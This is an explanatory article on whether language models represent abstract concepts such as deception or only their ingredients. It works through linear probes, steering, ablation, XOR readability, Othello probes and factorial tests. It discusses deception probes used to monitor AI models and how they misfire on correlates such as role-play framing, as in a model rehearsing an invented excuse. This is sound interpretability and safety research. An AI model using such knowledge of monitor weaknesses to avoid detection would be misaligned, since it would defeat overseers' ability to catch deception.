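# Does a model represent an abstract concept, or only the ingredients that predict it?

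## Background: concepts, their ingredients and directions in a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from those numbers whether a concept is present, for example whether the model is lying or whether a request is dangerous. Probes interest people who work on AI safety because a probe takes little compute to run and uses the model's internal activity, which may differ from what its words suggest. But a high score on test data doesn't show whether the model computes the concept itself or only several simpler properties that usually occur together when the concept is present, because a probe can score well in either case.

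In *Position*, a paper on weak evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour by AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two deception probes on a language model rehearsing a lie. They told the model that it was an actor playing a student. In the script, a teacher asks why the student's work is late, and the student replies, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." The model recited the line. Both probes flagged at least 87% of such recitals, although the model was openly rehearsing and misled nobody.

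The model may have a signal for deception that activated in the wrong place. Or perhaps it has no such signal, and the probes responded to an invented excuse, a role-play and an awkward talk with someone in authority, all of which are common in the texts used to train deception probes. Both explanations predict the same scores on ordinary test data.

### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) uses the notation A₁(X) = E(X) for the first activations, which an embedding layer computes from the input X, and Aₗ(X) = Bₗ(Aₗ₋₁(X)) for those of each later layer, which are computed from the previous layer's. A readout turns the last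 activations into a prediction of the next token. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A concept direction is a direction in a model's activation space along which researchers read or change a concept.

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight and adds up the results:

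s = w·h + b

The weights are w, b is a constant and s is the score. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For ambition, they prepared 11,854 short texts, half with the concept and half without. They ran the texts through several models. At each layer, they kept either the last token's activation or the average activation over all tokens. Then they adjusted the weights until the score separated the two sets. Another function converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, and the concept counts as present if that number is above 0.5.

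The difference in means is a cheaper way to get a direction:

v = mean(h when the concept is present) − mean(h when it is absent)

It needs no fitting, but it picks up every property whose average differs between the two sets of texts, including properties unrelated to the concept.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ordering gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negatives above positives. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold above which the probe flags an example. A deception probe with a high AUROC on data like its training data can still score nearly every recital above that threshold.

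Two other techniques change the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes a direction or component and observes what happens. For a direction u of length 1 the usual formula is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

after which the activation has no component along u at all. Steering adds a direction instead:

h′ = h + εc

where c is the concept's vector and ε sets the strength. Beaglehole and colleagues apply this at every layer and every token position, with an ε that varies by concept and by model.

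### The linear representation hypothesis

Working with directions makes the most sense if the model stores concepts as directions. The linear representation hypothesis is that it does. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a compact version in which each concept Cᵢ has its own vector cᵢ, and the activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts that apply.

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

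Under this hypothesis, a probe detects a concept by finding its vector in the sum, and steering strengthens the concept by adding more of that vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the hypothesis as the basis of steering.

The hypothesis has a strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that the feature is not among those that are directions. Lee and colleagues want each claim to be about one feature, in one model, at one location inside it, on one body of data.

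They also separate two claims that researchers often conflate. The claim about formation is that a linear readout recovers the feature, meaning that there are weights W and a constant b for which the average error of Wh + b, as a prediction of the label, is at most some tolerance ε (a different quantity from the steering strength above). The claim about use is that the model's later computation depends on the representation, so that altering it produces the corresponding change in the output. A probe by itself can support only the claim about formation.

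In theory, a model can have room for a vector for something as abstract as deception. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes features that a model stores linearly from features that a linear readout can recover, and finds that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even when both are required. But having room for a deception vector doesn't mean the model has one, and the sum above holds equally well whether the cᵢ include deception or only falsehood, intention and tone.

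### Derived concepts and their ingredients

A derived concept is one whose presence depends on several simpler conditions. Deception, for example, requires that a speaker say something they believe is false and that they say it in order to create a false belief. Danger depends on whether something could cause harm, how bad and how likely the harm is, and who is exposed to it. A stack of blocks is stable if, at every level, the weight above rests over the support below, so its stability depends on each block's position and mass.

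An ingredient is a simpler property that either helps make up a derived concept or usually accompanies it. A constitutive ingredient is part of what the concept is. Deception, for example, requires the purpose of creating a false belief, and without that purpose a false statement may be a mistake, a joke or a recital. An incidental correlate accompanies the concept in the data without being part of it. Tall stacks fall more often than short ones, for example, but a tall stack can be stable. For deception, Gupta and colleagues name high-stakes vocabulary, "villainous" personas, role-play framing and negative sentiment as correlates that may trigger a probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) adds two that are harder to spot by reading the text: whether an answer complies with its instructions, and how likely the model was to produce it.

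Careful data design can remove some correlates. Abdelwahab and colleagues wrote their examples in pairs that share a sentence template, so that sentence structure could not reveal the label. In one pair, one speaker aims to reach a million followers this year, and the other needs the followers to see something. But only the ambitious sentence has a large number and a deadline, which often accompany ambition without being ambition. Matching on one cue leaves the others to chance or to the habits of the person or model that wrote the examples.

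What counts as constitutive also depends on how a concept is defined, and deception researchers do not share a definition. Von Klinski and colleagues say an AI lies if it "states something it believes to be false". They take a model's beliefs to be what it consistently answers as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, which they check by sampling five answers to each question. Under that rule, a model that plays a medieval physician and asserts medieval medicine is lying, because it contradicts its default answers. Gupta and colleagues label a model that plays a medieval peasant as honest, because its falsehoods come from the character's limits and are not meant to fool anyone. A probe that flags both characters as deceptive is right by the first standard and wrong by the second, so anyone who claims that a model represents deception first has to specify the definition.

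### Four possibilities

Suppose that a probe for a derived concept scores well. At least four states of affairs inside the model would explain it.

1. *Separate signal.* The model computes a signal for deception as such, and later layers use it. The same signal could then feed a refusal to mislead, a warning to the user and an answer to the question "was that honest?" In this case the model represents the concept in its own right.
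2. *Ingredients only.* The model carries falsehood, the speaker's aim, tone and so on, and nothing inside it puts them together. The probe, which sits outside the model, does that through its weights.
3. *Task-specific combination.* Later layers put the ingredients together when a task calls for it, for example when a prompt asks whether a character lied. The result feeds that one answer and no reusable signal forms.
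4. *Related directions.* The model has one direction for outright lies, another for misleading omissions, perhaps another for bluffing, and these have a part in common.

*Related directions* has some initial support. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a general deception probe flagged many innocent pieces of fiction, while a probe built from prompts about overt lies did much better on a set of questions about known facts. But the overt-lie probe may only have tracked whether statements were correct, as the paper suggests. Correctness is an ingredient, so the result fits *ingredients only* about as well.

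Researchers can distinguish between the possibilities by combining four kinds of evidence: the probe's score, ablation, steering and the transfer test, in which they train a probe on one kind of situation and test it on another. The table lists the results to expect under each possibility.

| Possibility | Probing | Transfer test | Ablation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signal | High AUROC; the signal adds something to what the ingredients already predict | Performance holds where the usual ingredients and the concept come apart | Several behaviours that depend on the concept get worse; knowledge of the ingredients survives | Those same behaviours shift together; judgements about the ingredients stay put |
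| Ingredients only | High AUROC if a weighted sum of ingredients follows the labels; nothing is left over once they are accounted for | Performance falls when the mix of ingredients changes | Effects follow whichever ingredients the direction contains, or there are none | Tone, topic or factual accuracy changes, with the concept changing only as a by-product |
| Task-specific combination | A signal appears in later layers when the prompt poses the task, and is weak otherwise | Performance falls from one task to another, even on the same situations | One task suffers and others do not | Answers to that task change and other behaviour does not |
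| Related directions | Each probe does well on its own kind of case | Performance carries over in part, best between similar kinds | Removing one direction mostly affects its own kind; removing the common part weakens all of them | The common part moves every kind somewhat; each specific part moves its own |

Several things can obscure these tendencies. A model with a separate signal for the concept may hold a second copy of it elsewhere, so the signal may be present even if an ablation changes nothing. Gupta and colleagues point to work in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differs from the best vector for steering it. A failed attempt at steering therefore doesn't make a direction less useful for detection, but it does weaken the case that the model uses it. A model may also represent only the ingredients in its early layers and a combined signal in later ones.

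A linear probe for a concept can also do poorly when the model represents the concept's ingredients. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and coauthors on a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%. A stone's colour follows from whose stone it is and whose turn it is, but a weighted sum of those two facts can't give the colour, because "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. So *ingredients only* predicts that a linear probe will succeed when a weighted sum of the ingredients predicts the concept, and fail when the concept depends on how they interact. Deception has elements of both, because falsehood and an intent to mislead each make it more likely,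 but a strict definition requires the two together.

### What makes something a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a "representation", and in that sense every model represents everything it processes. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for an internal state that stands in for something and helps to explain what the system does. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns three criteria from that literature into tests for language models. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

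Probes test for information. If Z is the property and h the activation, the information they share is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activation. A probe's average loss can never fall below H(Z | h) in expectation, so a probe with a low loss guarantees that the shared information is high. One known loophole is that a probe can memorise which words go with which label. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, close it with a control task: they train a second probe on random labels for the same words and subtract its score from that of the first.

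The subtraction does not distinguish a concept from its ingredients. If an activation contains the information that a statement is false and that the speaker means to mislead, it also contains the information that the statement is deceptive. This holds however the model has arranged the two facts, so all four possibilities pass the information test.

The criterion of use is harder to satisfy. Harding proposes an intervention that reduces the information about the property and leaves the activation otherwise unchanged. If the model's performance then gets worse, the model was using that information. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers read an activation, so the intervention has to make every plausible probe for the property less certain. One of Harding's examples is a model that must supply the verb in a sentence about a man with some children. If the model relies on whether each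 noun is singular or plural, removing that information should make "wave" and "waves" about equally probable. The intervention also has to preserve information about other properties, because if it damages the model's ability to process the grammar, either loss could explain the worse performance.

These two demands conflict for a derived concept. A model might have signals for falsehood and intent, plus a separate signal for deception. If only the deception signal is removed, a probe can still use falsehood and intent to predict deception with the same confidence, so by Harding's standard the information remains. If falsehood and intent are removed too, a drop in performance may be due to the loss of those ingredients. Such an experiment can show that a model relies on information about deception, but a comparison with the ingredients is needed to determine whether the model represents deception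 separately from them.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a rival account to Harding's, with four jointly sufficient conditions. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The main disagreement is that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, whereas Yetman thinks a representation should help to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps its owner get from any point in the city to any other. This matters for *task-specific combination*. A combination that the model forms only when someone asks whether a character lied could meet Harding's criteria for that question, but it would explain little about the model's behaviour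 elsewhere. A probe for monitoring all kinds of conversation needs something closer to what Yetman describes, a representation that the model uses across many tasks.

Yetman also drops the criterion of error, arguing that a representation can be accurate without leading to success, and can lead to success without being fully accurate. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will fail reliably, and a map that gets only the highways right will serve a driver who never leaves them. The criterion is still useful for probes, because it separates the model's errors from the probe's, which can otherwise look the same. Harding counts an activation as wrong when it leads the later layers to process an input as though it had a property it lacks. In the actor's case, the model is wrong if those layers process the recital as deception, so that it stops, for example, or adds a warning that the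 excuse is invented. If they process it as a rehearsal and the probe still flags deception, only the probe is wrong.

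## Why a probe can succeed when only the ingredients are represented

A linear probe can score perfectly on a concept for which the model has no signal at all. Suppose a model tracks two properties of a statement. Let a be +1 if the statement is false and −1 if it is true, and let b be +1 if the speaker aims to mislead and −1 otherwise. Under a strict definition, the statement is deceptive only when a and b are both +1. The model stores each property along its own direction:

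h = a·u + b·v

where u and v are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The activation contains nothing else, so this is *ingredients only* by construction. No part of the model has worked out whether the statement is deceptive.

Now give a linear probe the weights w = u + v. Because u·u = v·v = 1 and u·v = 0, its score is

s = w·h = a + b

A deceptive statement scores 2, a statement with only one ingredient scores 0, and a statement with neither scores −2. Every deceptive statement outscores every other statement, so the AUROC is 1. The difference in means gives the same direction. If the four combinations are equally common, the average activation is u + v for deceptive statements and −(u + v)/3 for the rest, so the difference is 4/3(u + v).

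The activation takes three values along u + v. A signal for deception itself would take only two, because an honest mistake is no more deceptive than a true statement made in good faith. The probe supplies the cutoff, somewhere between 0 and 2, that turns the sum into a yes or a no. A later layer of the model might apply a similar cutoff, but the AUROC is not evidence that one does.

### When the ingredients come apart

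Real datasets rarely contain all four combinations in equal numbers. Suppose both ingredients are present in 50% of the training statements, both are absent in 40%, and each mixed case makes up 5%. The table compares this mix with an even one. It also shows the outputs of a simpler probe that reads only a and predicts deception whenever a statement is false.

| a (false) | b (aims to mislead) | Deceptive? | a + b | Share in training | Share in an even mix | Probe reading a alone |
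|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Yes | 2 | 50% | 25% | Right |
| +1 | −1 | No | 0 | 5% | 25% | Wrong |
| −1 | +1 | No | 0 | 5% | 25% | Right |
| −1 | −1 | No | −2 | 40% | 25% | Right |

The probe that detects only falsehood is 95% accurate on the training mix and 75% accurate on the even mix. Its AUROC, with ties counted as half, falls from 0.95 to about 0.83. On a dataset of only false statements, some lies and some jokes, it flags every statement and its AUROC is 0.5.

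Training would not settle on a alone in this noiseless example, because a + b does better, but it might in a real model. The signal for b may be faint compared with the noise, or the model may store b in a form that a linear probe can't read, or may not track b at all. Reading b also adds at most five percentage points on the training data, so training only weakly favors a probe that uses it.

A probe that combines the right constitutive ingredients has no such weakness. The sum a + b exceeds 1 exactly when both ingredients are present, and this holds by definition of the concept, however often each combination occurs. A transfer test that changes the mix of ingredients may therefore not expose *ingredients only*. It will expose a probe that reads only some of the constitutive ingredients, and accuracy will fall most for a probe that relies on an incidental correlate. If a villainous tone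 matches the label in 95% of training examples but only half of the examples elsewhere, the accuracy of a probe that reads the tone will fall from 95% to 50%.

### Sums, AND, OR and XOR

A linear probe can read any weighted sum of the properties that a model stores as directions. With a threshold, some logical combinations come free as well:

a AND b: a + b − 1 > 0

a OR b: a + b + 1 > 0

No weighted sum of two ingredients can separate the cases where exactly one is present, the exclusive or (XOR), from the cases where both or neither are. Suppose a and b are each +1 when the ingredient is present and −1 when it is absent, and some score w₁a + w₂b + k is positive in both mixed cases and negative in the other two. Adding the scores of the mixed cases cancels the weights and leaves 2k, so k must be positive. Adding the other two scores also leaves 2k, so k must be negative, which is a contradiction.

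A linear probe can reliably compute AND from the ingredients only if each ingredient is roughly all or nothing. If two ingredients vary evenly between 0 and 1, and the concept requires both to exceed 0.5, the positive cases fill one corner of a square, and no straight line separates that corner exactly from the rest. A probe with equal weights is right at best about 92% of the time. This matters for a concept such as danger, because the severity and likelihood of harm both come in degrees.

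The part that a linear probe can't supply is the product ab, which is +1 when the ingredients agree and −1 when they differ. A true concept signal c, equal to +1 for deceptive statements and −1 for all others, contains that product:

c = (a + b + ab − 1)/2

If a model stores c along a separate direction, a linear probe can recover the XOR, ab, by computing 2c − a − b + 1. But a readable XOR doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned to combine the two properties.

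A 2024 finding by Marks makes it hard to argue that a probe succeeds only when the model represents the concept itself. *Compressed Computation* (2025) recounts that Marks found directions for the XOR of two features to be common in language models. In the main experiments, Marks took statements about where cities are, some of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. Linear probes on a middle layer of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, though it's hard to see why a model would need that information. Marks had expected the experiment to fail, but every other pair of features Marks tried gave the same result.

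Several explanations are on offer. One is chance: a large network applies so many nonlinear steps that some direction will happen to carry the XOR. Marks tested this by shuffling the model's weights, which keeps their overall statistics and destroys what the model has learned, and took the results to count against it. Another is that the model computes many useful features that happen to overlap with a AND b, and a probe can add up their faint traces. A third is interference. If the model writes a along a slightly different direction when b is present, say u + δ instead of u − δ, then

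h = a(u + bδ) + b·v = a·u + b·v + ab·δ

and the product has a direction of its own, although nothing in the model was built to compute it.

*Compressed Computation* favours a related explanation, that XOR is readable as a by-product of computing other functions. In a toy network that learns to compute ANDs, the same neurons also make XOR and other Boolean functions readable. Reading XOR takes larger weights, though. With the weights the paper gives for its four classes of neurons, the vector for XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the vector for a single feature. Most training methods penalise large weights, so a probe will tend to read the single feature instead.

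That preference probably explains why XORs don't harm generalisation more. If a probe learns to detect *a* on data where *b* is always absent, the XOR of *a* and *b* always equals *a*, so the training data can't distinguish them. If the two signals were equally strong, the probe would weight them equally, and on data where *b* was always present they would cancel, reducing the probe to chance accuracy. Marks found that probes generalised better than that. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, though one trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones.

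The finding gives another reason to doubt the common assumption that if a linear probe can read a combination of features, the model must have computed it for some purpose. This was already doubtful for AND, which a linear probe can read from the ingredients alone. It now looks doubtful for combinations that can't be read that way, because interference can make them readable too. Even a trace of the product ab, the one part of a deception signal that goes beyond falsehood and intent, could be a side effect that no later layer uses.

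### Nonlinear probes and the Othello board

A nonlinear probe can compute an XOR by itself. With two hidden units, it can form

|a + b| = max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b)

which is 2 when the ingredients agree and 0 when they differ. The activation need contain only a and b. The more a probe can compute, the less its success reveals about the model.

The Othello model from the previous section shows how this can mislead careful researchers. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, without the rules or the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, so they tested whether it tracked the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes for colour did poorly, but probes with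 one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7%. On a randomly initialised network, the same nonlinear probes never got below about 25% error, so the probes could not have been computing the board from leftover traces of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a nonlinear representation of the board.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg ran the later experiment with "mine" and "yours". Their linear probes for ownership were slightly more accurate than the best nonlinear probe for colour (99.6% against 98.7%), and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical accuracies for ownership. Colour is an XOR of ownership and turn, so the simplest explanation is that the network stored ownership along linear directions and the nonlinear probe combined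 it with the turn. The comparison with a random network rules out a probe that computes the board from raw moves, but not one that computes colour from ingredients the network has learned.

Intervention experiments are good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, but they couldn't show whether it represents stones as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe classified one stone as the other colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.72 with no adjustment. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction. Both edits work because, at any given turn, changing a stone's colour is the same as changing its owner.

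The network also does not always need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game onwards, the legal moves often became correct at an earlier layer than the complete board did. They suspect that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when few squares are empty. The separate linear directions found by earlier probes may also be a projection of a more organised representation of the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) fits a probe made of one vector per square, one per colour and a matrix that binds them together, and recovers the earlier linear probes from that probe's parameters.

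Linear probes are a sensible default because they limit what the probe itself can contribute. But a linear probe can still compute an AND or OR of the ingredients, and strict definitions of deception have the form of an AND.

### Why the best probe differs from the concept's own pattern

Even if a model has a signal for a concept, the weights of a good probe may look nothing like that signal, because they have to both pick it up and cancel whatever obscures it.

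Let d be the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how the activation's components vary together among examples with the same label. A good direction w should put the average scores of the two classes far apart relative to the spread of scores within each class, so it should maximise

J(w) = (w·d)² / (wᵀΣw)

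The length of w makes no difference, because it multiplies the top and the bottom equally. Setting the derivative to zero shows that Σw must be a multiple of d, and so

w ∝ Σ⁻¹d

This is the Fisher discriminant. It points along d itself only in special cases, for example when the components are uncorrelated and vary equally.

The simplest example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) has two brain-recording channels. The first measures a signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and the second measures the heartbeat alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best classifier gives both channels equally large weights. The second channel contains none of the signal, so a surgeon who used the weights to locate it might operate in the wrong place.

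Their second case has numbers. Two classes differ by d = (3, 0), so only the first channel differs between them on average. Within each class the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. Then

Σ⁻¹d = (0.45, 0.90)/0.063 ∝ (1, 2)

and the channel that carries no information about the class gets twice the weight of the one that does. The extra weight pays off. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the weighted combination reaches 0.92.

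Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, which extracts the signal, and distinguish it from the pattern, which is how the signal shows up in the data. For a single filter, multiplying by the covariance of the data turns one into the other:

pattern ∝ Cov(h)·w

In the example, this returns (1, 0), the correct answer. Similarly, in a language model's activations, a deception probe with a large negative weight on hostile tone may be subtracting tone that contaminates another component. Someone who read the weights as a description of deception would then wrongly conclude that deceptive text is less hostile. The need to subtract contamination is also one reason the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it, even if both involve the same signal.

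Using the pattern instead of the filter corrects one misreading, but not the main one, which is to conclude that the model represents a concept when it represents only the ingredients. In the two-ingredient example, the pattern and the filter are both u + v, and the model still has no signal for deception.

### Probes that detect a concept that isn't there

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested what happens when a concept is missing and a correlate is present. They trained text classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so encoding it would not have helped the classifiers. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicts another, and the missing concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". They then trained a probe to find the missing concept. When the concept's label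 agreed with the classifier's own label in half of the examples, as expected by chance, the probe correctly scored only about 50%. As the agreement rose, so did the probe's accuracy. If the two labels agree in 80% of examples, a probe that detects only the classifier's label will predict the concept's label with 80% accuracy.

The encoders were small by current standards, but neither the arithmetic nor the theorem that Kumar and colleagues proved alongside the experiments depends on size. They showed that a probe that maximises the margin, meaning the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, may use correlates even when the concept's own feature separates the classes perfectly.

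Suppose p is the concept's own feature, m is a correlate, and most examples have (p, m) = (1, 1) or (−1, −1). In a few examples the correlate has the wrong sign, but these are clear cases of the concept's presence or absence, at (3, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses p alone and a probe that weights p and m equally both classify all these examples correctly. The nearest examples are at a distance of 1 from the first probe's boundary and √2 from the second's, so training selects the second. But if a new example has the concept without the correlate, at (1, −1), the second probe gives it a score of zero, which is exactly on the boundary.

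Newer tools can trace which features contribute to a probe's score. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) does this for four probes on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, after replacing part of each layer with learned features that are easier to interpret. Much of the toxicity probe's score came from two first-layer features, one for insults about intelligence or sanity and one for expletives and slurs. The most informative feature for sentiment was active in 87 of 100 cases and responded almost identically to positive and negative reviews, so it seems to mark the kind of text rather than its sentiment. The reasoning probe used a feature for phrases of the form "formal or casual". One of the main features contributing to the truth probe's score responded to place names; the false statements in that dataset put capitals in the wrong countries.

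Such a list doesn't show that these concepts lack signals of their own. A model that computes toxicity has to compute it from something, such as slurs. But place names and the phrasing of a comparison are properties of the datasets, and a probe that depends on them will work less well on other data. Palit and colleagues also removed the features that contributed to the toxicity probe's score but not to the model's next word. The average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next word never changed. They take this as evidence that a model recognises a concept and chooses its output through separate mechanisms. The result is equally consistent with the rest of the model not using what the probe measures, although the next word alone is a narrow test of use.

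### What control tasks rule out

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task, the check against memorising mentioned earlier. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. They call the difference between a probe's part-of-speech accuracy and its control-task accuracy selectivity.

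| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, and the nonlinear one could have got most of the way by memorising.

However, selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) proposes a method that queries a model through learned prompts. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, so selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, although other evidence ranked it as the best. The paper attributes this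 to a mistaken assumption behind control tasks, that the representation contributes nothing to the control score.

The more serious limit for derived concepts is that random labels are unrelated to everything, including the ingredients. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is too strong for a derived concept, unless "encodes" means only that the information is there. If thousands of statements in the two-ingredient example are given random labels, a probe gets only about half of those labels right, because statements with the same a and b have identical activations. The probe gets all of the deception labels right, so its selectivity is about 50 points, the maximum for a task with two equally likely answers, even though the model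 has no signal for deception. A probe that relied on a villain's tone would have equally high selectivity, as long as tone matched the deception labels.

A control can instead target a particular correlate. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer. Activations from earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well merely by detecting the step. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same step, which preserves each step's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 of the main probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than the step.

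A researcher could do the same for deception by shuffling labels among statements with the same tone, then among statements on the same topic, and so on for every known correlate. The method fails for the ingredients that constitute deception, because statements that are all false and all meant to mislead have the same label, so shuffling their labels changes nothing.

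## Looking for something left over once the ingredients are accounted for

Under a strict definition, falsehood and intent settle whether a statement is deceptive, so shuffling labels can't separate deception from the two of them. A researcher can instead write statements with all four combinations of the ingredients and check whether part of the activation depends on the combination. Suppose there is such a part, and add it to the two-ingredient activation:

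h = a·u + b·v + γ·ab·w

The vector w is a third direction, and γ is the strength of the product ab along it. If γ is zero, this reduces to the *ingredients only* case.

### The factorial test

A design that includes every combination of its factors is called factorial. The researcher averages the activations for each combination, which gives

h(+,+) = u + v + γw

h(+,−) = u − v − γw

h(−,+) = −u + v − γw

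h(−,−) = −u − v + γw

and then computes

h(+,+) − h(+,−) − h(−,+) + h(−,−) = 4γw

The u and v terms cancel. This contrast is the difference that intent makes to false statements minus the difference it makes to true ones. Anything that all four groups share also cancels, as does a side effect of just one ingredient. For example, if false statements are shorter than true ones by the same amount whatever the speaker's aim, length cancels.

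A signal for deception itself contains the product ab, so part of it remains once the ingredients are accounted for. If the model adds κ·c·w to the two ingredients, where c is +1 for deceptive statements and −1 for all others, the contrast is 2κw. But a signal for any other single combination would give a contrast of the same length, such as −2κw for honest mistakes. To tell these signals apart, the researcher can compare the four averages along w, assuming w is at right angles to u and v. With a deception signal, the deceptive average is at κ and the other three are at −κ. With a signal for the product alone, deceptive statements and true statements made in good faith are together at one end, and the two mixed cases are at the other.

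Noise also produces a leftover. If each of 4,096 components has a noise variance of 1 and each combination has 100 statements, the contrast will be about 12.8 units long even when γ is zero. To solve this, the researcher splits the statements into two halves, computes the contrast in each, and takes the dot product of the two contrasts. The result is close to zero on average unless both halves contain the same leftover.

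### Signals that leave nothing over

Some separate signals are invisible to the factorial test. Suppose a model judges danger by adding severity and likelihood, writes the sum along its own direction w, and refuses requests on that basis. Then

h = a·u + b·v + κ(a + b)w = a(u + κw) + b(v + κw)

and the contrast is zero. The researcher would find two ingredient directions, both tilted towards w, and no sign of a third signal. A better analysis of the same activations wouldn't help, because the two sides of the equation describe the same vectors. Only the way later layers use w could reveal the danger signal.

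Whether a concept leaves something over can also depend on the scale on which the model stores it. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, prove that the activations a model learns from next-token prediction are approximately a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of concepts, given the text. The theorem has conditions, including that the text leaves almost no doubt about which concepts apply. If falsehood and intent are independent given the text, then

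log p(deceptive) = log p(false) + log p(aims to mislead)

A signal on this scale is a sum of one term per ingredient, so the contrast is zero even though deception is an AND. The log-probability that a statement is *not* deceptive is not such a sum, and its contrast is about −1.5 if each ingredient has a probability of 0.9 when present and 0.1 when absent. A model could therefore encode the same information about deception in both cases but pass the test in only one.

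The opposite error is at least as likely, because ordinary steps in a neural network create products. A neuron that computes max(0, a + b) outputs 2 for deceptive statements and 0 for the other three kinds, so its contrast is 2. Later layers may not use that neuron, and the incidental XOR signals described earlier suggest that unused combinations may be common.

### The factorial test on words in context

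Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, ran a test of this kind on six language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their ingredients were a word and its grammatical class. "Walk", for example, can be a noun or a verb. If M(i, c) is the average activation for word i in class c, then

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

where μ is the overall average, α belongs to the word, β belongs to the class, and γ is what remains. With two words and two classes, γ is the factorial contrast up to a constant. They used 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object, and estimated each part's size from two halves of the data.

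At the deepest layer, γ made up 10–25% of the structure for nouns and verbs, compared with 4–8% for the class. For subjects and objects, γ made up 5–9%. At the embedding layer, before the model had processed any context, it was below 1% in every case. Houghton and colleagues also removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained a probe on what was left to tell noun uses from verb uses within each word. The probe was 90% accurate on one model and 94% on another, and its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the labels.

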